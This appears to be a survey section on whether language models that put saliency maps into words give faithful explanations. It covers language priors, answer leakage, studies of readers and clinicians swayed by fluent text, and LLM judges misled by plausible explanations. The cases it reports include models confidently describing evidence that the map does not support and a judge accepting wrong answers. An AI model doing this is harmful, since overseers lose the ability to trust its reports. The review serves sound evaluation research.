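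In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) measured how well a language model can justify an answer when given only the question and answer. They trained a text-only version of the small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) to write reasons for correct answers, along with versions that also received information about the photo, such as the objects in it. Crowdworkers judged whether each reason supported the answer, once with the photo hidden and once with it in view.

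The table gives the shares they found plausible for 250 questions from VQA-E, a dataset that takes its reference reasons from image captions:

| Source of the reason | Photo hidden | Photo shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without visual information | 68.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 with the most helpful visual information | 69.5% | 63.3% |
| Reference reasons | 64.3% | 66.5% |

When crowdworkers couldn't see the photo, they scored the text-only model's reasons slightly higher than the references. When they could see it, the model's score fell by 21 points, but they still found almost half of its reasons plausible. Ordinary scenes are predictable, so guesses about them are often right.

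Vision-language models can do the same when they have no useful image. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to decide whether a photo supported a statement about a man washing dishes. When the researchers replaced the photo with an all-black image, the model still wrote that "the image shows a person standing in front of a sink".

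*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat the leading models and the average radiologist on the test questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

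GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt stated that there was no image and asked for a guess. Telling a verbaliser that the map is missing may similarly make it more cautious, which would lead researchers to underestimate its language prior. Removing the map and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged is probably a better way to measure that prior.

### What moves ZS-A2T's score

For translations of attention maps, the most direct evidence comes from Salewski and colleagues, who changed one part of ZS-A2T at a time. Compared with the standard version's CIDEr score of 38.1 on VQA-X, these are the scores after some of the changes:

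| Change | CIDEr | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo instead of the masked image | 37.6 | −0.5 |
| Line break after the question | 35.8 | −2.3 |
| Map from RISE or a relative of Grad-CAM instead of rollout | 30.1 to 33.5 | −8.0 to −4.6 |
| Prompt without "Answer and explain:" | 21.6 | −16.5 |
| OPT-125M instead of OPT-6.7B | 18.5 | −19.6 |
| Five example explanations in the prompt | 49.6 | +11.5 |

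Removing the mask lowered the score less than adding a line break did. On SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that two sentences mention, the whole photo even scored slightly higher than the masked image (10.8 against 10.5).

Matching OPT's sentence against a picture clearly helps, since the average of eight text scores was lower at temperatures *κ* below about 40, which weaken the influence of the image-text matching. Blacking out the parts of the picture that rollout didn't mark makes little difference, at least on these measures.

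Masked images made from maps other than rollout led to lower scores than the whole photo, so the choice of visible regions does affect the text. The scores may be lower because Salewski and colleagues tuned the threshold for rollout, and the same threshold may hide too much with other maps. Rollout's mask might have so little effect because it usually leaves the main objects visible, so the matching would favour much the same words with or without it.

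The effect of model size is also hard to interpret, because a larger language model has a stronger prior but also produces better candidates for the matching. Ferrando and colleagues also got better descriptions from larger language models when they switched on single visual features while giving the language model a blank image. Their prompts contained no answer to justify, so the gain probably didn't come only from better guessing.

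The effect of the five examples is easier to interpret. They came from other questions and contained no information about the current question's map, yet they raised the score 23 times as much as the mask did. Salewski and colleagues observed that the resulting sentences were closer to the dataset's style, in which many explanations start with "the" or "there". CIDEr is therefore partly measuring whether OPT writes like the annotators.

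### Why the mask made so little difference

Salewski and colleagues suggest two explanations. ALBEF's internal reasoning may have been wrong, with rollout failing to mark the regions responsible. Or OPT may already have predicted the common-sense reason from the question and answer, leaving little for the map to change. If "cheese" is the obvious word after "it has a lot of", OPT will produce it with almost any picture of a pizza.

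The measure may also be insensitive, because the VQA-X annotators weren't explaining ALBEF's behaviour. Suppose the map correctly marked the lid of a pizza box, which ALBEF had relied on. The language model might write "it is in a pizza box" from the masked image and "it has melted cheese" from the whole photo. If the annotators wrote about cheese, CIDEr would give a higher score to the second sentence, which was written without the map.

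Marasović and colleagues relied on human judges for a similar reason, since two explanations can both be plausible without being paraphrases. The mask could also have changed many sentences while leaving the averages nearly equal, if some moved closer to the references and others moved further away. Counting the changed sentences would help to settle this, as would giving the verbaliser another photo's map.

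A similar ambiguity appears in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which tested Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photo. Deleting 75% of the image tokens at random lowered accuracy by only about 3%. The models may have been able to guess many answers without using the photo, or the remaining tokens may have contained enough of it to answer correctly.

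The other two ZS-A2T results would be much easier to interpret if we also had the CIDEr score of OPT with the same prompt and no picture. A score of 37 would mean that image-text matching adds almost nothing, while a score of 20 would mean that the picture matters a great deal and only the mask is dispensable. The temperature experiment suggests something closer to the second case, but its average of eight scores can't be converted into CIDEr.

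### "Tired"

ZS-A2T explained one answer by saying that a person was tired, a reason that seems to have come entirely from the language model's prior. Salewski and colleagues count this explanation as a failure, although they find it very plausible.

The matching formula makes such failures hard to avoid because it only compares the candidates with each other. In the earlier example, cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 gave shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cosines of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 would give the same shares, even though all three sentences would fit the image badly. One candidate always wins, and the program cannot report that nothing OPT suggested is visible.

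A program could keep the original cosines and flag a sentence when they are low. This might catch some cases like "tired", but not a guess that happens to fit the photo. For example, OPT might mention cheese because most pizzas have it, and the masked image might show cheese too. The sentence would then pass the check, even though OPT would have written it anyway.

### The same map for "yes" and "no"

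Including the answer in the prompt causes a related problem, often called label leakage. A verbaliser given the answer "no" will write a reason for "no", whether or not the map contains one.

Take the question "Is that healthy?", which Salewski and colleagues use to illustrate their prompts, and suppose it refers to the pizza. The masked image shows melted cheese, tomatoes and peppers. OPT has written "it has a lot of" and now has to choose between two words. In this invented example, the matching shares are the same for both answers, and only OPT's probabilities change:

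| Candidate | Share *f* | *p* after "no" | *p* + 0.7*f* | *p* after "yes" | *p* + 0.7*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheese" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| "vegetables" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The output is "The answer is no because it has a lot of cheese" in one case and "The answer is yes because it has a lot of vegetables" in the other. Both sentences are faithful to the map, which marks both foods. A reader who sees only one could easily take it as evidence that ALBEF had a good reason for its answer, even though the same map would equally support the opposite answer.

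A separate map for each answer would help if "yes" depended on the vegetables and "no" on the cheese. But vegetables and cheese often lie in the same patch of a pizza, so even two correct maps might look almost identical.

The supplement to the ZS-A2T paper has some evidence of this effect. ALBEF answered 57.9% of the GQA-REX questions correctly. When Salewski and colleagues replaced ALBEF's answers in the prompts with the correct ones, ZS-A2T's CIDEr score rose from 113.5 to 122.8. Rollout doesn't depend on the final answer, so the masked images were the same both times.

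The prompts differed only on the questions ALBEF got wrong, and there only in the answer they contained. ZS-A2T scored 136.5 on the questions ALBEF got right, so changing the answer alone must have raised its score on the others from roughly 82 to 104.

The higher-scoring translations also described ALBEF less accurately. If ALBEF answers "red" when asked the color of a blue bus, a translation for someone investigating the error should be about "red". A prompt containing the correct answer, "blue", produces a sentence about an answer ALBEF never gave. LangXAI's prompt includes both the correct answer and the task model's, so its explanations could mix the two.

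Salewski and colleagues point out that 122.8 is still well below 136.5, and conclude that ALBEF's selection of the right regions also matters. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because the questions ALBEF gets wrong are harder to explain.

Leaving the answer out of the prompt would remove this kind of leakage. The verbaliser could describe the marked region, and a person could then judge whether the description supports "yes" or "no". The text would be less satisfying to read because it would no longer explain the answer. The question would still contain hints, so a strict version would have to leave it out as well.

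### When a verbaliser reports its own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) is a better-controlled study of the language prior from a neighbouring field, where a language model describes another model's internal activations. It examines whether those descriptions contain anything the describing model couldn't have worked out from the original input.

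In one test, the verbaliser had to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the activations of a model that had processed the country's name. When Llama 3.1 8B served as both models and the verbaliser was trained, it answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% when it received the input text instead of the activations. Ministral 8B scored 61% with activations and 68% without them. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that the verbaliser used the activations.

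The researchers then tested facts that weren't in the verbaliser's training data. They trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food or a country of origin. Verbalisers without this training answered none of the questions correctly from the model's activations. In the reverse case, the verbaliser had been trained on the biographies but the model under study hadn't. The verbaliser still answered correctly 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute, although the facts couldn't have come from the other model's activations. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

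In another version, the biographies used realistic names but had shuffled attributes, so a person's name no longer hinted at a likely country or food. The verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

A verbaliser for image maps could make the same kind of mistake whenever a task model uses an unusual feature. If ALBEF had learned to recognise pizzas by the red print on their boxes, OPT would probably not suggest "red print" as a candidate. The prior is most convincing when the task model relies on features people would expect, but it does the most harm when people most need an explanation, because the model is relying on something else.

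### Would training help?

Language models can learn to describe internal processes much better than they do without training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on tens of thousands of examples, with reference answers from established methods for analysing networks. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the first task in this table and Qwen3-8B for the others:

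| Task | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what activates an internal feature (similarity to a reference, out of 100) | 40.1 | 76.2 |
| Predict the output after a change to an internal activation | 5.0% | 64.0% |
| Predict the answer after the removal of a hint from the question | 8.9% | 83.4% |

The last task is closest to explaining an answer about a photo. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer. About half of the answers changed, but untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, a problem that training largely fixed.

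*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain for descriptions of internal features. Untrained Gemma 3 27B agreed with the reference descriptions in 1–3% of cases. After training on 1,500 examples, it agreed in 36–74% of cases, depending on the test set, and after 48,000 examples, in 52–81%. The paper cautions that agreement doesn't make a description correct, because the references are inferred from texts that activate the feature.

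These results don't carry over directly to image maps. Both studies used only text models, which received the internal vector itself for the tasks about internal features and activations. A map doesn't record whether the task model used the cheese's colour or its texture, so training can't recover this from the map. A verbaliser trained on many maps might learn which property usually matters in such a region and guess more accurately, but the improvement would come from a better language prior, and the remaining errors would be harder to notice.

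The trained models also had the advantage of explaining themselves. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict how Qwen3-8B would respond to the removal of a hint, it reached 58.1%, compared with 83.4% for Qwen3-8B predicting its own responses. ZS-A2T's verbaliser is a separate model from ALBEF, which was fine-tuned to give short answers and so couldn't easily write the explanations itself. A current vision-language model that both answers questions and writes explanations might be better suited to explaining itself.

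The choice of training examples would matter too. Training on VQA-X would teach a verbaliser to explain why answers are right. To teach it what a task model relied on, researchers could cover parts of many photos, record which of these changes alter the model's answer, and train the verbaliser to predict the results. A program could collect these examples without human explanations. But the verbaliser would learn from the experiments, and the map might become unnecessary.

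*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) comes close to this approach for classifiers that combine images and text. It trains an explainer with interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal state with the state from a different input. The explainer did better than other methods on a measure of causal faithfulness that the researchers adapted for such classifiers. It explains the classifier's behaviour rather than translating a map, so it lacks the main advantage of the zero-shot methods, which can put any map into words without new training.

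## What does a language model get wrong when it reads a map, and do readers notice?

In 2023, Tursun and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a neural network could classify a photo of a cat and a dog, and described two heatmaps to it with captions written by their program. One heatmap came from the network's neuron for "tiger cat" and the other from its neuron for "bull mastiff". The prompt contradicted itself about what they highlighted:

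| | Heatmap 1 | Heatmap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Tiger cat | Bull mastiff |
| Object in the prompt's introduction | Cat | Dog |
| Object in the caption | Dog, at the top | Cat, at the bottom |

If the captions were right, the cat neuron had responded to the dog and the dog neuron to the cat, which would be a serious fault. ChatGPT repeated both captions correctly. It then wrote that each heatmap showed "a high degree of activation on the corresponding object" and concluded that the network could probably classify the image accurately. It added that it would need to know more about the training data, architecture and performance to be sure, but this caveat would apply to any network and doesn't address the contradiction.

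The mix-up was probably the researchers' mistake. Their figure shows the dog's heatmap first, while the prompt introduces the cat neuron first, so someone may have pasted the captions in the wrong order. They include the exchange among their examples of well-written and informative reports, so they apparently didn't notice the contradiction either.

In another version of the example, the descriptions matched the neurons, and ChatGPT reached the same favourable conclusion. Its verdict seems not to have depended on whether the cat neuron responded to the cat. This second report also ends with the incorrect statement that strong activation of the "tiger cat" neuron would probably lead the network to classify the image as a dog.

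ChatGPT's other reports went along with what the question implied. It said a network was likely to be useful for locating birds, based on a single photo. When asked about the shortcomings of a network that had recognised a go-kart, it suggested that the training photos might have shown go-karts without drivers, although the caption contained nothing about the training photos.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues encourage this kind of guessing in their prompt for heatmap overlays. They ask the verbaliser for possible reasons for the attention pattern and suggest similar-coloured areas and complex backgrounds, but the verbaliser can't get such reasons from the map.

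These are single exchanges with a model from 2023. A current model would probably detect the mismatch between a cat neuron and a dog, since both appear as words in the prompt. A mismatch is harder to detect when one side of it is a patch of colour on a photo.

### A ring on a wooden background

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a small test of this harder case. The researchers asked GPT-4o to name individual features inside an image encoder. For one feature, they gave it a photo of a ring in front of a wooden background, along with a heatmap overlay. The heatmap marked the wood and gave the ring no weight, but GPT-4o described the ring.

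The researchers then explained the heatmap in more detail, included the code that generated it in some prompts, and tried sending only the overlay, without the original photo. GPT-4o still described the ring, and identified the wood texture only when they sent a masked image. Masks also worked consistently for other features and images.

This was an informal test of one model from 2024, and the researchers had no correct labels to check its answers against. But the error resembles one that Ferrando and colleagues found, in which language models gave a bird as the label for a feature that responded to branches. In both cases, the model described the object that most people would mention first.

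If the map of the pizza photo marks the tablecloth, a verbaliser that describes the pizza anyway would make the task model look sensible.

Large tests of how well 2026 models read heatmaps on photos are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns charts, and it is mixed. Dong and Crisan review two studies that used a standard test of chart reading. In one, GPT-4o and Gemini did worse than people and relied on prior knowledge. In the other, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini did as well as people or better.

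We can't learn much about heatmaps from either result. A bar chart usually has labelled axes that give each bar a definite meaning, while a red patch on a photo has only the meaning the prompt gives it. Dong and Crisan admit that interpreting their own attention maps can be more of an art than a science.

### Scores in brackets

The most detailed study of these errors is by Feldhus and colleagues, but their maps cover words, not images. The task model was BERT, a language model they used to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and AG News articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Integrated Gradients gave each word a score, which was positive if the word counted towards BERT's answer and negative if it counted against it.

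The verbaliser was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It received the text with a score in brackets after every word, for example "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". The prompt also included BERT's answer and asked GPT-3.5 to explain it briefly, based on the scores. The researchers had first tried listing the words and scores separately, but GPT-3.5 matched more words with the wrong scores that way.

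For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that finds high-scoring words and phrases and inserts them into templates such as "The words … are most important". The program copies the words directly, so it can't change or invent them. Its output is repetitive, and the researchers expect that it wouldn't satisfy people without technical knowledge.

To measure how much of a map reaches the text, they calculate its coverage:

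*coverage = sum of the scores of the words mentioned / sum of the scores of all words*

The study counted only positive scores, which add up to 1.04 for the four words above. A sentence that mentions "definitely" has a coverage of 0.75/1.04, or 72%, while one that mentions "movie" has only 14%. A person explaining the answer might well prefer "movie", because "definitely" seems to mean so little.

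GPT-3.5 showed a similar bias. Its texts mentioned the highest-scoring words less often than the templates did, particularly when these were function words, such as articles and prepositions, which few people would expect to matter. Instead, they included more intuitive words. For an article that BERT had classified as Business, GPT-3.5 described "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words.

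Some translations changed words from the original text. GPT-3.5 often corrected typing errors and once replaced "not reliable" with "unreliable", which does little harm. But it also turned "good premise" into "bad premise", so a reader with only the translation would think that the review criticized the premise when it praised it.

The most common error the researchers counted was misinterpreting negative scores. GPT-3.5 interpreted them correctly in all the AG News texts but in only 72.5% of the IMDb texts. In the IMDb task, "negative" can describe either a score or a review's sentiment. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that the classifier had predicted negative sentiment because of the "high negative importance scores", when these scores counted against that prediction. The prompt didn't explain what a negative score meant, so a better prompt might have prevented some of these errors.

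GPT-3.5 flagged BERT's answer as questionable for 55% of the reviews and 23% of the articles that BERT had misclassified, and almost never when BERT was right. These flags could help someone find errors. However, GPT-3.5 had the whole review and could classify its sentiment without using the scores, so the flags may have had little to do with them.

### Better ratings, worse predictions

The researchers then tested how well each format helped people understand BERT. The ten participants had a background in computational linguistics but little or no experience with methods for explaining models. They saw a text with one kind of explanation, predicted BERT's answer, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The researchers had removed BERT's answer and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's explanations.

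| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: correct predictions | 90.75% | 87.50% | 94.06% |
| IMDb: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| IMDb: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| AG News: correct predictions | 79.83% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| AG News: helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| AG News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

On IMDb, participants rated GPT-3.5's texts the most helpful and predicted BERT's answers most accurately with them. On AG News, they again rated these texts the most helpful, but their predictions were the least accurate. They did only about 2 percentage points worse than with heatmaps, a gap that could easily be chance with ten participants. The gap was wider for articles that BERT misclassified, where participants were right 64.5% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts and 70.2% with heatmaps.

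The misclassified film reviews show the opposite pattern, with 84.7% for GPT-3.5's texts and 74.5% for heatmaps, possibly because IMDb has only two answers. If GPT-3.5 writes that it is unclear why the classifier gave this answer to an enthusiastic review, the reader can work out that the answer was "negative". On AG News, the same doubt still leaves three topics to choose from. GPT-3.5 had received the classifier's answer in its prompt, so part of its advantage on IMDb may come from hinting at that answer rather than from describing the map well.

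Participants seemed to have little sense of when a text had misled them. When they predicted the wrong answer on AG News, they still rated GPT-3.5's texts 5.10 on average for ease of understanding, compared with 4.08 for heatmaps. The helpfulness ratings were closer, at 4.40 for the texts and 4.14 for heatmaps.

Afterwards, eight participants filled in a questionnaire rating how useful they found the features of GPT-3.5's texts, from 1 to 5. They rated summaries of the input (4.75) and associations (4.50) highest, and gave numeric scores only 2.38. This is awkward for anyone designing a verbaliser, because the map contains only numeric scores, and the features people liked best came from the input text and GPT-3.5's general knowledge.

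Feldhus and colleagues also had a second language model, T5-large, predict BERT's answers from the explanations alone. On AG News, T5-large was right 69% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts and 92% with the templates, and on IMDb, 81% and 94%. The researchers take this as support for their suspicion that GPT-3.5's texts are less faithful.

This comparison is probably unfair, though. GPT-3.5's scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 120 articles and 80 reviews, the numbers of texts in the human study. The templates' scores don't, so the two were probably tested on different texts. For the human study, the researchers deliberately chose many texts that BERT got wrong (almost half of the articles), which makes its answers much harder to predict. This may explain some of the gap.

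### Clinicians and wrong advice

The participants in that study had no practical use for the explanations. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each of them looked at 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by an AI system, such as "pneumonia", and decided whether the finding was present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a short text for 20, and with both for the rest. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time.

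A network trained on radiology reports generated the texts from the classifier's image features and suggested finding, rather than by translating the maps. The experiment therefore shows how people react to fluent text, but not how well a verbaliser reads a map.

Averaged over all cases, the kind of explanation did not significantly affect participants' accuracy. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Overall, they agreed with the system in 67.3% of cases with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

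Accurate statements could make this worse. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which is different from how faithful it was to the model. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with an explanation the radiologists had rated relatively highly than when it came with no explanation. Similarly, if a task model calls a quiche a pizza, an explanation that accurately mentions melted cheese and a round crust makes the wrong answer easier to accept.

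Participants preferred the texts to the maps by a wide margin. They thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. They also rated the texts, case by case, as the most useful for deciding whether a suggestion was right.

When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct maps as more useful, presumably because a bright spot in an implausible place made them suspicious. Kayser and colleagues found no such effect for text explanations.

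This is a serious problem for translation because a verbaliser can turn a strange map into an ordinary sentence. A clinician who sees the bright spot outside the lungs might become suspicious, but a text about "signs of pneumonia in the lower lung" would give no reason for suspicion. ChatGPT did something similar when its input showed that a cat neuron had responded to a dog and it reported that nothing was wrong.

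Some of these results may not hold up, because Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The only effect they specifically describe as remaining significant is a benefit from showing text and map together.

### When the reader is another model

Researchers increasingly use multimodal models to check other models' output, and may be tempted to check translations this way too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In some cases, it also received an explanation that GPT-5.4 mini had written to support the answer.

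The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plain one. Arguments written with special persuasion techniques had about the same effect, so an ordinary plausible explanation was enough to mislead them. Judges even accepted more than a third of the answers they had originally called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

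The explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to agree, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)*

*c = ½ · [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]*

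The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 0 for a share of 50% and negative values for anything lower. A higher *d′* means that the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. A lower *c* means that it accepts answers more readily. The average rates above give these values:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
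| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, but they became much more willing to accept any answer. The clinicians' higher rate of agreement with text suggests a similar tendency in people. Overall accuracy can hide this effect, since the judges' average fell by less than 2 points.

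The judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was just empty phrases, and all 14 became much stricter when it came from a different question. A judge would therefore probably object to a translation about a train station attached to a photo of a pizza, but would be less likely to object to one that mentions pepperoni where there is none, because pepperoni supports the answer "pizza".

Contrary to the general pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations misled Luna on a second dataset. The effect was largest in open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so better models may be harder to mislead. The study didn't include any maps, and the judges assessed whether answers were correct, not whether explanations were faithful.

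Models can also differ from people in how they use explanations. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), GPT-4o and human judges both rated some kinds of explanation clearly more useful than others. In an objective test, the kind of explanation affected the humans' accuracy but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o failed to evaluate the explanations on the objective measure, even though its ratings looked reasonable.

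### Words and map together

The map alone is not a good alternative, because people misread maps too. Participants in Achtibat and colleagues' study were most confident with a kind of map that helped them no more than guessing. Feldhus and colleagues' participants consistently found GPT-3.5's texts easier to understand than heatmaps, and even the dull templates had a small advantage over heatmaps on IMDb, though not on AG News.

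Showing both the text and the map may be the best option. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the combination did best when a correct suggestion had a good explanation or a wrong one had a poor explanation. In these cases, participants with both were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 4.5 points more than with a map alone, and 7.1 points more than with text alone. They spent an average of 43.1 seconds on each X-ray, hardly longer than with text alone (42.8).

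When the explanation and the suggestion didn't match, their accuracy with the combination was 3.9 points lower than with no explanation, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

For translations, the map would at least let readers catch some of the verbaliser's errors. Anyone who saw the heatmap on the wood would notice that a sentence about the ring didn't fit it. A reader could also spot a bright tablecloth that the text left out. But checking takes some effort, and a fluent sentence may make readers think they don't need to look.

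The benefit could also be smaller than in the X-ray experiment, where the network that wrote the texts had its own access to the classifier's image features, so the text could contain information that the map lacked. A translation that agrees with the map only confirms that the verbaliser read the map correctly. It gives no further evidence that the task model relied on the marked region.

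## How can the faithfulness of a translation be tested?

No single test covers the whole chain from task model to map to text to reader. Weight randomisation, which the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, checks only whether a map depends on what the model has learned. Asking people to predict the model's answer from a text checks only the text's effect on its readers. The most common scores for translations compare the text with an explanation that a person wrote, so they don't check any link in the chain directly.

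### Similarity to human explanations

Salewski and colleagues used several such scores for ZS-A2T, including CIDEr and BLEU, while the evaluation of LangXAI relied mainly on BERTScore. BLEU is the easiest to work out by hand. It takes the share of words in the text that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

*BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)*

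There is also a penalty for short texts, which makes no difference in this example.

Suppose the task model's "yes" to the pizza question depended on the lid of the delivery box. An annotator who knew nothing about the model wrote "there is melted cheese on a round crust". Here is how two translations would score against that reference:

| Translation | *p₁* | *p₂* | *p₃* | *p₄* | BLEU | Faithful to the model? |
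|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it has melted cheese on a round crust" | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.68 | No |
| "it has a lid with red print" | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 | Yes |

The faithful sentence scores zero because its only match is the word "a". CIDEr would give less weight to filler such as "on a", and BERTScore would also count "gooey mozzarella" as a match for "melted cheese", but both would still rank the wrong sentence first. These scores can reward faithfulness only if the task model used the evidence a person would mention, and the test is meant to find out whether it did.

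Translations of wrong answers are even harder to evaluate because, as Salewski and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what a good one should contain. They describe three options: leave these cases out, put the correct answer into the prompt, or score them like all the others, as they did for their main results. On VQA-X the choice hardly affects the CIDEr score, which stays between 37.4 and 38.1, because ALBEF got only 74 test questions wrong. But none of the options works for someone investigating a model's errors. Leaving out the wrong answers removes the cases that person needs, and the other two options reward a text for resembling an explanation of an answer the model didn't give.

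### Checking the text against the map

When a map covers words, a program can do some of the checking. Feldhus and colleagues used one to check whether the words cited in a translation occur in the input, and to count how many of the highest-scoring words the translation mentions. The first check would detect that GPT-3.5 had changed "good premise" to "bad premise", unless "bad" also appeared elsewhere in the review.

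To test a text that describes a table of scores, researchers use a second language model to extract the text's claims. *How good is my story?* (2024) does this for texts about SHAP scores, which give each input feature a positive or negative share in a prediction. It measures faithfulness separately from similarity to human-written texts. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature, compares them with the original table, and sends any mismatches back to the model that wrote the text for correction.

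Such checks can also reveal errors caused by the language prior. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), every language model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but the models had more trouble with signs. Average sign accuracy was lowest on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, mainly because some features counted in an applicant's favour but sounded bad, such as having no checking account, and the models followed their expectations instead of the scores they were given. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable decision, a model would invent a reason.

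A program could find these errors because the table's entries have names and signs. An image map has no entry called "cheese", so the first step is to link each phrase in the translation to a region of the photo. A segmentation model, which outlines the object that a phrase names, could do this, though it would add its own errors. Coverage is then the share of the total map score that lies in the regions mentioned, much as it is for words.

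With images, the size of a region also matters. These are invented figures for the pizza photo:

| Region | Share of the total map score | Share of the photo's area |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 45% | 20% |
| Crust | 20% | 10% |
| Lid | 25% | 20% |
| Tablecloth | 10% | 50% |

"There is melted cheese on a round crust" has a coverage of 45% + 20% = 65%. "There is a pizza with cheese and a crust in a box on a table" reaches 100%, but it just lists everything in the photo without indicating what the map emphasised. Feldhus and colleagues also want translations to be concise, so they don't aim for full coverage.

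One possible correction is to divide the coverage by the share of the area that the text mentions. The first sentence scores 65/30, or about 2.2. The second scores 100/100, or 1, which is the average score for a text that names regions at random. "It is on a table" scores 10/50, or 0.2.

Even the corrected figure doesn't measure whether the text gets properties right, because "burnt cheese" covers the same patches as "melted cheese". It also doesn't distinguish a text based on the map from one that came from the language prior and happens to mention the cheese.

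### Swapping the map

Changing only the map is a more direct test of whether the text depends on it. The design below is a proposal, not a published test, and its numbers are invented.

1. Choose 100 photos with questions, and record the task model's answers and maps.
2. Have the verbaliser write a text for each case with the real map.
3. Have it write more texts with the same photo, question, answer and instructions, but change the map each time. Use the real map again, then no map, then the map of another photo, and finally an inverted map, in which every score *v* becomes 1 − *v*.
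4. Ask a judge who doesn't know which map produced which text whether each new text names different visual evidence from the first one.

A change from "melted cheese" to "gooey cheese" wouldn't count, but a change from "cheese" to "box" would. The results might look like this:

| Map in the second prompt | Texts that name different evidence |
|---|---|
| Same map again | 12 of 100 |
| No map | 30 of 100 |
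| Another photo's map | 33 of 100 |
| Inverted map | 52 of 100 |

The first row is necessary because many verbalisers choose their words partly at random. Even ZS-A2T samples the trial endings of its sentences. Without this row, a reader might attribute all 52 changes in the last row to the map, although that row exceeds ordinary variation by only 40 percentage points. With 100 cases, that difference could be off by about 12 points in either direction.

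In this example, another photo's map has less effect than the inverted one because people tend to put the main object in the middle of a photo, so the borrowed map may also mark the pizza. A map of random dots would avoid this, but it wouldn't look like any real map, and the text might change only because the verbaliser couldn't recognise anything.

The row without a map seems to suggest that the verbaliser ignored the map in 70 cases. That would be too hasty, as a closer look at the same 100 cases shows:

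| | Inverted map changes the evidence | Inverted map doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence without a map | 26 | 44 |
| Different evidence without a map | 26 | 4 |

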